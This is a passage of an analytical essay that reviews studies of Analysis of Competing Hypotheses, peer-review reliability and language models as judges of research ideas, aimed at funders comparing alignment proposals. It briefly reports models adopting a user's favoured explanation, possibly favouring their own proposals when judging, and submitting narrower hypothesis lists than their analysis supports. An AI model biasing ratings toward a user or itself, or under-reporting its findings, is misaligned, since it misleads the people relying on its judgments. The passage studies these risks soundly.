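Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020) tested a larger sample, 191 law students, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*. Some learned about ACH and the others about bias in general. All of them read about a criminal case with one main suspect and chose 6 questions to ask from a list of 24. Half the questions on the list were about incriminating information and half about exonerating information. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions and gave the exonerating evidence more importance, whereas students with confirmation bias would have looked for more reasons to think the suspect guilty.

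There was therefore no bias against the suspect for ACH to reduce, so the study provides little evidence about how well ACH works on biased people. It provides better evidence about whether people use the method. Only about a third of the students who had learned ACH reported using the matrix, and on average they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100.

The trial of 50 British analysts found no improvement in accuracy, and Dhami and colleagues (2019) describe its evidence on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias as mixed.

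### How much a null result can show

Otzipka and Volbert's experiment found no significant effect of ACH on bias, but that doesn't mean ACH had no effect. The gap between the two sides' Evidence Scores was .14 without ACH and .23 with it. Their published averages and standard deviations give a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ACH made, from narrowing the gap by .20 to widening it by .38. Since narrowing the gap by .14 would have removed the bias, the data are consistent with ACH eliminating the bias, having no effect, or more than tripling the gap.

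Otzipka and Volbert had planned for 206 participants, but 78 volunteers failed the questions on credibility assessment, and the researchers settled for fewer. They calculated that 159 people gave them an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The smaller trials had much less chance of detecting an effect. If ACH reduced bias by half a standard deviation, which is usually called a medium-sized effect, a simple comparison of two groups of 23 people would miss it more than half the time, and a comparison of two groups of 12 would miss it nearly four times in five.

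Small trials can also exaggerate a real effect. With only a handful of people in each group, a difference has to be very large to reach significance, so chance has often inflated the differences that do. If ACH does help people without experience, the true benefit is probably much smaller than a fall from .77 to .19.

Several null results together are stronger evidence than one. If ACH had a real benefit and three independent trials each had an even chance of detecting it, all three would miss it only one time in eight. A large and dependable reduction in bias therefore looks unlikely, but the trials could easily have missed a modest one. The experiment on law students shouldn't count towards this total, because the students had no bias for ACH to reduce.

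The studies also disagree because they measured different things. Cheikes and colleagues measured how strongly people rated evidence, Maegherman and colleagues measured which questions people asked, and Otzipka and Volbert measured which evidence people stressed. ACH could affect one of these without affecting the others. The control groups differed too. Some received no method, while the German experts already had to look for alternative explanations, so ACH could add less.

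People also start with different amounts of bias, and a method for correcting a bias will do little for those who have already learned to avoid it. Without ACH, the analysts in the Iowa study had a correlation of .18, compared with .77 for the non-analysts. Law students may have learned to give a suspect the benefit of the doubt.

### Turning the matrix on its side

*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) tested the layout of the ACH matrix, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, separately from the rest of the method. The researchers gave 161 students and staff at a British university a problem with two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, and told them whether each piece was consistent with each hypothesis. One group saw this information in Heuer's layout, one saw it with the rows and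 columns swapped, and one read a paragraph about each hypothesis.

The researchers arranged the evidence so that people who relied only on supporting evidence would choose Hypothesis A, while people who relied only on contrary evidence, or who weighed both, would choose Hypothesis B.

| Layout | Chose A, as if relying on support alone |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses across the top (Heuer's) | 61.8% |
| Hypotheses down the side | 39.2% |
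| Paragraphs of text | 67.3% |

Heuer's layout was hardly better than plain text, but swapping the rows and columns made a difference of about 23 percentage points. Dhami and colleagues think people find it easier to read across a page than down it. With the hypotheses down the side, a reader can go through all the evidence on one hypothesis before moving on to the next. In Heuer's layout, the reader has to remember the ratings for both hypotheses while working down the page.

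This seems to conflict with the British trial, in which ACH helped analysts recognise the most useful evidence, but the tasks are different. Comparing hypotheses on one piece of evidence is easiest in Heuer's layout, where the ratings are side by side, while reaching an overall view of one hypothesis may be easier when its ratings run across the page. Analysts could rate the evidence in Heuer's layout and then swap the table's rows and columns before drawing a conclusion, though nobody seems to have tested this. The layout also made no difference to whether people considered how credible the evidence was. In all three groups, about three quarters of those whose answers allowed a test took credibility into account.

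### Using support, contrary evidence or both

In a second experiment, Dhami and colleagues gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets similar problems, all in Heuer's layout. They used one pair of problems to separate people who relied only on contrary evidence, as Heuer recommends, from people who also weighed supporting evidence. Another pair differed in how credible the evidence was, so anyone who considered credibility should have changed their answer from A to B.

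| Evidence used | Share of participants | Changed their answer when credibility changed |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 66.1% | 98% |
| Support only | 19.4% | 72.7% |
| Contrary evidence only | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Most participants showed no sign of the bias that ACH is meant to reduce. Those who followed something like Heuer's rule were the least responsive to credibility, which is worrying for anyone who plans to rank proposals by counting objections.

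The percentages in the last column come from small groups: 39 of 40 people, 8 of 11 and 3 of 9. The difference between those who weighed both kinds of evidence and those who used only contrary evidence is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between the two one-sided groups could easily be chance. Some of the nine may also have been guessing, although nobody chose A on both of the problems used to sort people into groups, which guessers would have done about a quarter of the time.

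Participants chose which evidence to use, which is a better reason for caution. People who choose to weigh both objections and credibility may be more careful, and telling them to count only objections might not make them ignore credibility. An experiment that assigned people to one rule or the other would test this.

### What may hold for researchers comparing agendas

Partisan choice of evidence is the finding most likely to apply to alignment research. Otzipka and Volbert's participants had a letter, a phone call and about half an hour online, whereas a researcher may have colleagues, a salary and a reputation tied to one agenda. The researcher also has more freedom to choose evidence, because the objections to an alignment proposal are scattered across papers and conversations rather than collected in a case file. If supporters of a plan decide which objections go into the matrix, careful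 scoring won't correct a one-sided list. Critics of each plan could choose the objections instead, though none of these experiments tested that.

A researcher's high opinion of their own agenda isn't proof of bias, however. Otzipka and Volbert assigned people to a side at random, so they could attribute the average difference between the groups to the assigned side. But researchers choose their agendas, sometimes because they have seen good reasons that outsiders have missed. A funder who ignored everyone with a stake in a plan would be ignoring the people who know most about it. A better approach would be to ask those people for evidence and have others rate the plan.

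The results for experienced analysts are less reassuring than they look, because the Dutch analysts and those in the Iowa study had nothing to gain from either answer. Alignment researchers may judge an old naval accident just as fairly and still favour their own work. For the same reason, the apparent benefit to non-analysts may not extend to a funder's staff if they have already backed one of the plans.

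The group study was small, but it suggests an easy precaution. Reviewers could fill in their matrices alone before seeing anyone else's. A team that works on one agenda resembles the uniform groups, whose members grew more confident as they shared their matrices. Discussion between supporters of different plans might still uncover objections that individuals had missed, but mixed groups in the Iowa experiment did no better than people working alone.

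Funders could also borrow the credibility test from Dhami and colleagues. They could give a reviewer the same objections twice, describing a major objection first as an experimental result and then as a conjecture, and see whether the reviewer's ranking changes. If the ranking never changes, the reviewer is probably counting objections without weighing them.

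## Experiments in which language models fill in the matrix

Some of the mistakes people made with ACH were clerical, such as applying a scoring rule inconsistently or drawing a conclusion that didn't follow from the matrix. A computer program would do the sums correctly, and a language model could supply the ratings. A model could fill in the 420 cells for seven alignment proposals and 60 objections within minutes. It could also give a reason for every rating and rate each cell many times, so a reader could find the cells where its ratings vary.

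In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025), two older versions of ChatGPT rated the consistency of pairs of statements from 0 to 10, repeating each rating 100 times. The ratings were reasonable, and the models' reasoning was defensible, though sometimes flawed. Other prompts contained conflicting evidence about whether an aircraft that was shot down had been attacking or was a commercial flight. The researchers asked about "consistency", the word Mandel and Tetlock criticised as undefined, but could just as easily have asked how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

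### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

Averaging repeated ratings removes only the errors that differ from one run to the next. Suppose a model rates every objection to Plan A 0.3 points too leniently because its training text contained many sympathetic accounts of that plan. Over 20 objections, Plan A's total is off by 6 points, however often the model repeats the ratings. If 20 people each rated one objection, with independent errors of about 0.3 points, their errors would mostly cancel and the total would be off by about 1.3 points. A model that was equally lenient towards every plan would do much less harm, because all the totals would fall by the same amount.

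The user can introduce this kind of error without meaning to. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes how models that help with technical problems may adopt the user's explanation before gathering enough evidence. A funder who mentions a favourite plan in the prompt might therefore bias the ratings in that plan's whole column. One way to check is to fill in the matrix twice, telling the model in one run that the user prefers Plan A and in the other that the user prefers Plan B. If the ranking changes, the ratings partly reflect the user's opinion.

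Models may also favour their own work. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a November test on software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, Claude Sonnet 5 both proposed the explanations and was one of the judges. The paper warns of this bias. A model that helped write an alignment proposal would be a poor choice to rate it.

Using several models should help if their errors differ. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026) describes a "council" of ten models that rated how far 31 studies supported various hypotheses about the brain. The researchers measured agreement by the average squared difference between the two models' ratings in each of the 45 pairs. A large difference shows that at least one model is wrong, but models trained on much of the same text could agree because they absorbed the same mistaken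 opinion of debate or interpretability.

*Analytica* (2026) compares the predictions of systems that differ in how they gather evidence and how they combine it. Systems that gathered evidence in the same way made similar predictions even when they combined it by different rules, and the paper concludes that the choice of rule was only a minor refinement. If the same is true of alignment proposals, a funder may gain more from a better list of objections than from a better scoring formula.

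A program can at least detect contradictions among a model's ratings. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a method for choosing among options, the user compares two things at a time. Someone who rates safety three times as important as cost, and cost twice as important as speed, should rate safety six times as important as speed. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 test by Doe and Liu in which ChatGPT's comparisons looked plausible but were often inconsistent in this way. Unlike ACH, AHP doesn't require the options to exclude one another, which is an advantage for scoring alignment proposals.

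### Murder mysteries

The clearest evidence that investigative methods help language models comes from an experiment with short murder mysteries. *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More* (Lee, Kang and Shin, 2026) tested ten models using PRISM, a procedure that borrows techniques from criminal investigators and intelligence analysts. One stage filters the information in the story, and another structures the hypotheses. All ten models, large and small, did better with PRISM than with general-purpose reasoning strategies.

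Lee and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. They attribute 89 percent of the improvement beyond information filtering to structuring the hypotheses. That percentage doesn't show how large the improvement was. If the rest of PRISM added 1 percentage point to a model's accuracy after filtering, for example, structuring would account for only about 0.9 points. Structuring hypotheses is also a broader idea than counting the evidence against them, so the figure doesn't directly support the inconsistency score.

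The stories also suit this kind of method unusually well. They come from a benchmark introduced in *MuSR* (2023), which created each story by first choosing the murderer, then giving each of two suspects three facts, and then expanding those facts into a narrative. The murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect has two of these, plus a fact that merely looks suspicious, such as belonging to a gang. Because the same three things identify the murderer in every story, a model that knows to look for them has an obvious advantage.

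In these stories, the murderer has all three elements and the innocent suspect has only two. Once a model has found these facts, an inconsistency score will always identify the murderer, because only the innocent suspect gets a minus. Base rates don't matter, and every minus deserves the same weight. But a model that counted only supporting evidence would also be right every time, so success on these stories can't show that contradictions deserve more attention than support.

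*AgentCDM* (2025) trains models to reason in a way based on ACH. One model reads several others' answers and decides among them. With this training, Llama 3 scored 22.5 percentage points higher than a model working alone on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and Mistral 7B scored 29.3 points higher. Both are small models by current standards. The gains combine the benefits of seeing other models' answers, extra training and the ACH format.

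The trained models also did better than models that were only instructed to follow ACH. To test whether ACH itself caused the improvement, researchers could compare the trained models with others given the same amount of training in a different way of reasoning.

### Proposing hypotheses as well as comparing them

Most of the human trials left out Heuer's first step, generating hypotheses, because the experimenters supplied them. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this step with HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases from six fields. The researchers used a model to remove the conclusions from finished research papers, accident reports and similar documents while keeping the facts. The models under test had to propose hypotheses that someone could investigate, with evidence or a test plan for each.

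A case can have many good answers, so a judge model compares two sets of hypotheses and picks the better one. It makes each comparison twice, once in each order, in case it favours whichever set comes first. Zhong and colleagues turned the verdicts into ratings like those used in chess. The resulting ranking had a correlation of .98 with one based on 1,500 comparisons by human experts.

Zhong and colleagues ran 15 models with and without a library of 12 analytic techniques. One was Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the model marks each cell of the matrix consistent, inconsistent or not applicable and ranks the hypotheses by inconsistency score. Others included brainstorming, putting events in chronological order and arguing against the leading hypothesis. Each model chose which techniques to use and in what order. They report only the effect of the whole library, so the results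 don't show whether ACH helped.

The effect of the library varied widely across models. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points and raised its share of comparisons won from 12 to 21 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58 points and fell from 72 to 57 percent. Averaged over all 15 models, the change was almost exactly zero. But when the published ratings are grouped by field, the effect differs between two kinds of case.

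| Fields | Hypotheses requested | Models that improved | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, machine learning, social science | One | 3 of 15 | −25 |
| Finance, IT failures, accidents | Several | 11 of 15 | +25 |

One possible reason is that techniques for generating and comparing explanations are more useful when the answer can contain more than one explanation. The scientific cases also asked for a conjecture about something nobody had yet tested, while the others mostly concerned past events. Alignment proposals are more like the scientific cases in that respect, which is a reason for caution about giving a model a library of analysts' techniques.

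Zhong and colleagues also noticed what they call candidate compression, in which some models wrote a rich analysis and then submitted only a narrow set of hypotheses. A funder who used a model to list the ways a plan could fail would want to read the model's analysis as well as its final list.

A second judge model agreed with the first on only 66 percent of individual comparisons, but the two produced nearly the same ranking. Scattered disagreements in single cells may therefore have little effect on the overall result if a matrix has enough cells. The judge was poor at giving absolute scores. When it scored each entry from 1 to 5, the averages for all 31 entries fell between 4.00 and 4.85, although direct comparisons separated the same entries clearly.

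A model that rates each cell of a matrix separately may bunch its answers in the same way. With rival hypotheses, the analyst could ask for a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. This is harder with alignment proposals because many objections apply to only one plan. The model could instead compare two objections and pick the one more likely to defeat the plan it applies to.

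### Turning the matrix into an algorithm

*Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, an undated draft by Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, describes a version of ACH that a program can run from start to finish. The draft has no final results, so it is useful only as a design. It deals with forecasting questions, such as whether relations between two countries will be peaceful, tense or violent.

For every pair of hypotheses, a language model first suggests indicators that would tell the two apart, such as military exercises along a shared border. It rates how strongly each indicator implies or counts against each hypothesis, and the program converts these ratings into numbers from −1 to 1. The program then retrieves ten news articles, and the model rates how clearly each indicator appears in each article, from 0 to 1. A hypothesis's score is

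sum over all articles and indicators of (diagnosticity weight × presence in the article × rating for the hypothesis).

The program picks the hypothesis with the highest score. Supporting evidence gets a positive rating and contrary evidence a negative one, so both affect the score, whereas Heuer's ranking counts only contrary evidence. Aperstein and colleagues estimate that a question takes about 37 model calls and costs just over a cent with GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model.

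The diagnosticity weight is the variance of the indicator's ratings across the hypotheses, meaning the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. An indicator with the same rating for every hypothesis has zero variance and so no weight, while one rated 1 for violence and −1 for peace has a high variance and counts for more. The weight exaggerates strong evidence, although it sounds like what Heuer wanted.

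Suppose "strongly implies" is worth 1 and "weakly implies" is worth 0.5, while evidence against a hypothesis is worth -1 if strong and -0.5 if weak. There are two hypotheses and four indicators, and each indicator appears clearly in one article.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong indicator | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Each of three weak indicators | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
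| Total without weights | −0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Total with variance weights | 0.625 | −0.625 | |

The weights reverse the ranking. Suppose that the strong indicator favours Hypothesis 1 by 9 to 1 and each weak one favours Hypothesis 2 by 3 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, 3 to 1 is exactly half as strong as 9 to 1, so the ratings are accurate. If the indicators are independent, the three weak ones together favour Hypothesis 2 by 27 to 1, and including the strong one leaves Hypothesis 2 ahead by 3 to 1. The total without weights therefore gives the correct order, as does Heuer's count, which gives Hypothesis 1 three minuses and Hypothesis 2 one double minus.

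The ratings already reflect how diagnostic each indicator is, so weighting them by variance exaggerates the differences. If an indicator's ratings double, the gap it creates between the hypotheses doubles even without a weight. The variance quadruples, so the weighted gap grows eightfold. The program doesn't need the weight to remove uninformative indicators either, because they can't change the ranking. Variance would be more useful for sorting the rows, so that an analyst could check the most influential ratings first.

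The algorithm also shares two weaknesses with the original method. It treats the indicators as independent, so ten articles about the same military exercise would count ten times. Aperstein and colleagues say they hope to relax this assumption. The score also does not account for base rates, although the outcome that the crowd considered more likely happens about 83 percent of the time on the draft's prediction-market questions.

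### When nobody knows the answer

Researchers can measure how well a model solves a murder mystery because the designers chose the murderer, and a multiple-choice test comes with an answer key. Even in the vehicle-software test, researchers could check whether a model had pointed to the right part of the code for each of the 12 faults. Nobody can check a ranking of alignment proposals this way, because nobody knows which of them would work on the systems they are meant for, so no score would show whether a model's ratings unfairly favoured one proposal.

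The mysteries also have a closed list of suspects, one of whom is guilty, but a list of alignment proposals may not include any that works. HypoArena is closer to the alignment case because models have to propose the hypotheses themselves. However, its judge decides which hypotheses are better grounded and more useful, and those may still be false.

Some checks can be run without knowing the correct answer. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes a system in which several models act as specialist analysts. The researchers test how much the result depends on each model by removing every top-three hypothesis it contributed to and checking whether the best remaining hypothesis is less precise about where the fault lies. A funder could similarly remove all the objections from one model or one critic and check whether the same plan still ranks first. This is Heuer's sixth step,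 and a program could repeat it for every source of objections.

A funder could also run the whole procedure on old research plans whose outcomes are known, much as researchers have tested whether models can predict the results of research ideas. The outcomes would have to be absent from the models' training data, which is difficult to ensure for well-known plans.

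## How well objections predict the fate of untested plans

Testing a scoring method on old research plans would require plans that experts had criticised in advance and a record of how each one turned out. Nobody seems to have checked whether the number of objections to a plan predicts its outcome. But several studies have compared experts' ratings of research plans with later outcomes, and others have looked at how people react to criticism of a plan.

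### Ideas that experts rated before anyone tried them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, usually for a new way of prompting language models. Experts had already rated the ideas as written proposals. People had written 19 of them, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each participant received a random idea from a topic they preferred, then spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. New reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the finished projects.

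The random assignment makes this study unusually informative, because poorly rated ideas were as likely to be tried as highly rated ones. The table gives average scores out of 10 and the correlation between ideas' scores before and after the work.

| | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideas by people** | | | |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | .21 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | .02 |
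| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | .16 |
| **Ideas by the AI agent** | | | |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −.32 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | .17 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −.09 |

Before the experiments, the AI agent's ideas looked clearly better than the human ideas. Afterward they scored lower on every measure, though with 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. A funder comparing alignment proposals might be misled in the same way if a language model had written some of them.

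On average, the human ideas turned out about as effective as the reviewers had expected, but the reviewers' ratings barely predicted which of them would do well (a correlation of .02). With 19 ideas, the overall correlation of .16 is consistent with a true value from about −.3 to .6, and disagreement among reviewers also weakens any correlation. The study therefore gives no evidence that paper ratings are even moderately useful, though it can't rule out that they are.

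Si and colleagues also sorted the reviewers' comments by subject. Before the plans were carried out, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they complained about weak results, high computing requirements, poor generality and missing comparisons with other methods. They had almost entirely overlooked several of these weaknesses beforehand, so a list of objections to the untested plans would have omitted them. Some flaws could be found in the plans themselves. For example, one AI-written plan called for a dataset that doesn't exist.

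However, some of the new objections don't count against the ideas. If a paper leaves out an important comparison, the person who ran the experiments may be at fault. The overall score of the human ideas fell by 0.63 although their effectiveness hardly changed, perhaps because critics can find more to object to in a finished paper than in a proposal.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Comparing two ideas might be easier for experts than scoring one, but a majority vote of experts did no better than chance at it in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited 25 specialists in language processing and showed them 45 pairs of published ideas from their own research areas. Five specialists judged each pair, predicting which idea had done better on a set of standard tests. The majority was right about 22 of the 45 pairs,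 or 48.9 percent. Even picking the most accurate specialist on each topic in hindsight raised accuracy to only 60 percent.

Individual specialists sided with the majority of their own group 75 percent of the time. Five people tossing coins would side with their own majority about 69 percent of the time, so the specialists may have had little shared knowledge to draw on.

Wen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, so the specialists might do much better when one idea is plainly worse. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy on pairs like these could also be anywhere from about 35 to 63 percent.

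The language model GPT-4.1 did better after the researchers trained it further on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It got 64.4 percent of the specialists' pairs right, and 77 percent of the full test set of 1,585. Without the extra training, it and other leading models of the time did about as well as guessing.

All of these pairs came from published papers, and researchers seldom publish a method that loses to the older ones. A model could therefore do well by recognising which idea was the paper's own. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy didn't depend much on whether the newer idea had won, which counts against this explanation. They also tested the model on unpublished ideas from the experiment by Si and colleagues, asking whether each had beaten the existing method. It was right about 21 of 33, a score that coin tossing would match or beat about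 one time in twelve.

More recent models need less help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five of them to predict how much each of 288 proposed changes would raise or lower a machine-learning program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82 percent of the time, and the weakest, Kimi K3, 69 percent. Claude's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results overall, but for 94 percent in a task on toxic comments and only 39 percent in one on dog breeds. All five models underestimated large changes in score.

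The models had advantages that a judge of alignment proposals lacks. Their input included the existing program, its current score and usually the exact code of the change. Bansal and colleagues had also requested that half of the changes make the score worse, to widen the spread of outcomes. The proposals a funder compares are all supposed to help, which probably makes them harder to tell apart.

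The researchers found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to use a model as a judge. But those ideas were small technical changes with a measurable result, and a model might still favour its own work when judging a broad plan.

### Reasons and overall judgments

Results from training language models suggest that judges do worse when they write down weaknesses before reaching a verdict than when they give only a verdict. If weaknesses predict failure, writing them down first should help, and these results are the closest test of that.

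Wen and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4.1 to give only its prediction and another to write out its reasoning first. The first version was right 77 percent of the time and the second 48 percent. The researchers suspect that the examples of reasoning used to train the second version were poor, because the model had generated them itself and its predictions before training were no better than guessing.

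Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model to predict which of two research ideas would score higher. They used 10,619 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their test scores. A version that gave only its verdict was correct on 77.1 percent of the test pairs. They trained a second version to give reasons, first using worked comparisons from GPT-5 or published papers, then rewarding correct predictions. It was correct on 71.4 percent, which was better than GPT-5's 61.1 percent but worse than the version that gave no reasons.

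These comparisons covered strengths as well as weaknesses, and people may differ from language models. Reasons are also useful apart from any effect on accuracy, because other people can check them. A funder might accept accuracy a few percentage points lower to get a judgment that critics and supporters can examine. But the results don't support the idea that spelling out considerations improves predictions.

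People also have trouble turning a list of weaknesses into a score. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) process for judging medical research. Different reviewers assessed the same applications, and the researchers counted the strengths and weaknesses each listed. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research in it. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes a team member on their surprise that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

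A fixed scoring rule, like the one in ACH, would remove that disagreement. It wouldn't help when reviewers notice different weaknesses, or when one reviewer splits the same weakness into more pieces than another does. An easy precaution is to have the same people score every plan, so that a harsh reviewer is equally harsh on all of them.

According to UW–Madison, where Pier and colleagues worked, every application in their study had won funding, either immediately or after revision. Reviewers would probably have agreed more if the set had included some bad applications.

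Discussion can make reviewers on the same panel agree without making separate panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) summarises an earlier study by the same team, in which reviewers scored applications alone and then met in panels. Before the meetings, agreement among individual reviewers was .08, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. After discussion, it rose to about .67 within panels but fell to about −.05 between them. A single committee that reaches a consensus on alignment proposals may therefore feel much more certain than it should, since a different committee could have reached a different consensus.

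Choosing reviewers more carefully may not help much either. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another were related to how much they agreed. Several were, but most of the effects were small.

### Grant scores and later results

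NIH converts a review panel's score into a percentile, where lower numbers are better. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 found that grants with better scores had better results. Among applicants with similar records in the same field and year, a score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with about 15 percent fewer citations.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It included only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because applications with worse scores now rarely get funding. Within that group, the score accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in citations. In a random pairing of a grant from the more cited half with one from the less cited half, the more cited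 grant would have the better score only 54 percent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 334 produced no citations.

The two findings are compatible, because the first is about averages and the second is about individual grants. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, a 10-point improvement in score was associated with about 96 more citations on average. But an individual grant's citations typically differed by about 600 from the number its score would predict. The average difference is therefore nearly useless for choosing between two grants, even though it is easy to detect across 100,000 of them.

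Fang and colleagues also left out the grants with the worst scores, which are the easiest to tell apart from the best. They didn't adjust for the field or the year of the award. Citation habits differ between fields and have changed over time, so some of the variation in their data comes from differences that panels weren't trying to predict. The 1 percent figure therefore understates what reviewers know, though probably not by enough to make their scores a good guide to individual grants.

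Fang and colleagues accept that panels can separate sound applications from seriously flawed ones. This suggests that objections may be better for rejecting bad plans than for ranking good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* seems to support this. Pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 percent of the time on whether the poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time on the top-scoring ones.

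However, much of that gap could arise because high scores are rare. Suppose two reviewers each approve 30 percent of applications at random. The second will agree with 70 percent of the first's rejections but only 30 percent of the first's approvals. This could be mistaken for a shared ability to recognize bad applications, even though both reviewers chose at random.

### Plans that nobody carried out

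Grant studies usually follow only successful applications, because a project that never happened has no citations to count. For example, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 successful applications out of 2,063 in a study of the American Institute of Biological Sciences.

Many rejected projects go ahead in some form. *Intellectual Distance, Novelty, and Resource Allocation in Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research in which applicants gave up between a third and a half of the projects that reviewers had rejected. The rest presumably continued with other funding, but they may have changed, and a study of one funder's grants won't include them.

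Leaving out the rejected plans makes scores look less useful than they are. Suppose scores and results are both normally distributed and have a correlation of .50 across all applications. Among the top 11 percent by score, the correlation would be only about .23, because the scores in that group are close together. It also would not reflect how good a reviewer was at spotting hopeless plans.

This effect only partly explains why the NIH scores predict so little. A similar rough correction, for a group limited to the best 20 percent, raises the share of variation the scores account for from about 1 percent to between 3 and 4 percent. But the correction assumes that scores predict equally well across the whole range, which nobody can check without results for the rejected applications.

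This problem is worse in alignment research. If researchers abandon a plan because of an objection, they never find out whether the objection was right, and the critic's reputation doesn't suffer if it was wrong. A funder could learn more by funding short trials of a few plans chosen at random, including some with many objections. A plan can be worth trying even if nobody expects it to work. Fang and colleagues propose something similar for medical grants, in which reviewers identify the top 20 percent and a lottery chooses among them. This would save reviewers' time, but it wouldn't test whether they were right to reject the other 80 percent.

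Such a trial would need about 85 plans to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of −.30 between the number of objections and success. That might be possible for small experimental ideas like those in the study by Si and colleagues, but not for whole research agendas.

### How one critic affects another

The number of objections to a plan also depends on how reviewers respond to one another. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, studied this in two real competitions for medical research funding, in which 369 evaluators scored 97 proposals online without knowing who had written them. After giving a score, most evaluators saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented but presented as coming from other reviewers, and they could then change their own.

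On scales that ran up to 8 or 9, evaluators who saw scores lower than their own reduced theirs by .76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only .45, both relative to evaluators who saw similar scores. Lane and colleagues call this a negativity bias.

These two numbers overstate the evidence for the bias. Evaluators who had given a proposal the top score couldn't see a higher one, so the full comparison mixes people with different starting scores. Among evaluators who started in the middle of the scale and could have seen either a higher or a lower score, the changes were −.63 and +.56. Judging by the published standard errors, a gap that small could easily be chance. Adjusting for each evaluator's exact first score widens the gap, to −.66 and +.50, but the result still isn't conclusive.

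In the second competition, 85 percent of the explanations from evaluators who had seen lower scores were about the proposal itself, compared with 74 percent from those who had seen higher scores and 62 percent from those who had seen similar ones. In the remaining explanations, evaluators wrote, for example, that they were confident in their judgment. One evaluator, who had given a proposal 5 and then saw scores of 1 to 3, lowered the score to 3 and explained that the applicants had failed to control for an important factor. The objection may have been sound, but the evaluator had already read and scored the proposal, and wrote the objection down only after invented scores suggested that something was wrong.

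A prominent critique of one alignment plan could lead other researchers to look for more problems in it, and they would probably find some. An inconsistency score would then partly measure which plan had attracted the first critic. Reviewers working alone could reduce this problem by spending equal time on each plan before reading any published critiques.

The effect on funding can be large. Lane and colleagues looked at 160 cases in which the invented scores happened to match other reviewers' real scores. Evaluators lowered their score in 40 of these cases and raised it in 14. The revised scores would have moved four proposals out of the top ten in one competition and two out of the top five in the other. The researchers didn't follow the projects, so nobody knows whether the revised rankings were better or worse.

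Lane and colleagues also give a reason why looking for weaknesses may suit finished work better than plans. A completed paper's authors have already set out its strengths, so the reviewer's job is to find what is wrong. With a proposal, nobody yet knows how much good it would do if it worked, and a reviewer who looks only for weaknesses doesn't investigate that. The inconsistency score also leaves out this potential benefit.

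### Lower confidence and better judgment

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem to help teams find weaknesses in their plans. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. This is meant to be easier than asking whether the plan might fail, and to feel less disloyal. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared the premortem with ordinary critique and with lists of pros and cons, and found that it reduced people's confidence in a plan more than either alternative did.

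Whether that is an improvement depends on how confident people should have been. Suppose six of ten plans will succeed. One common measure of accuracy squares the gap between each stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and averages the results, so lower scores are better.

| Probability of success that the reviewer gives | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 80 percent for every plan | .28 |
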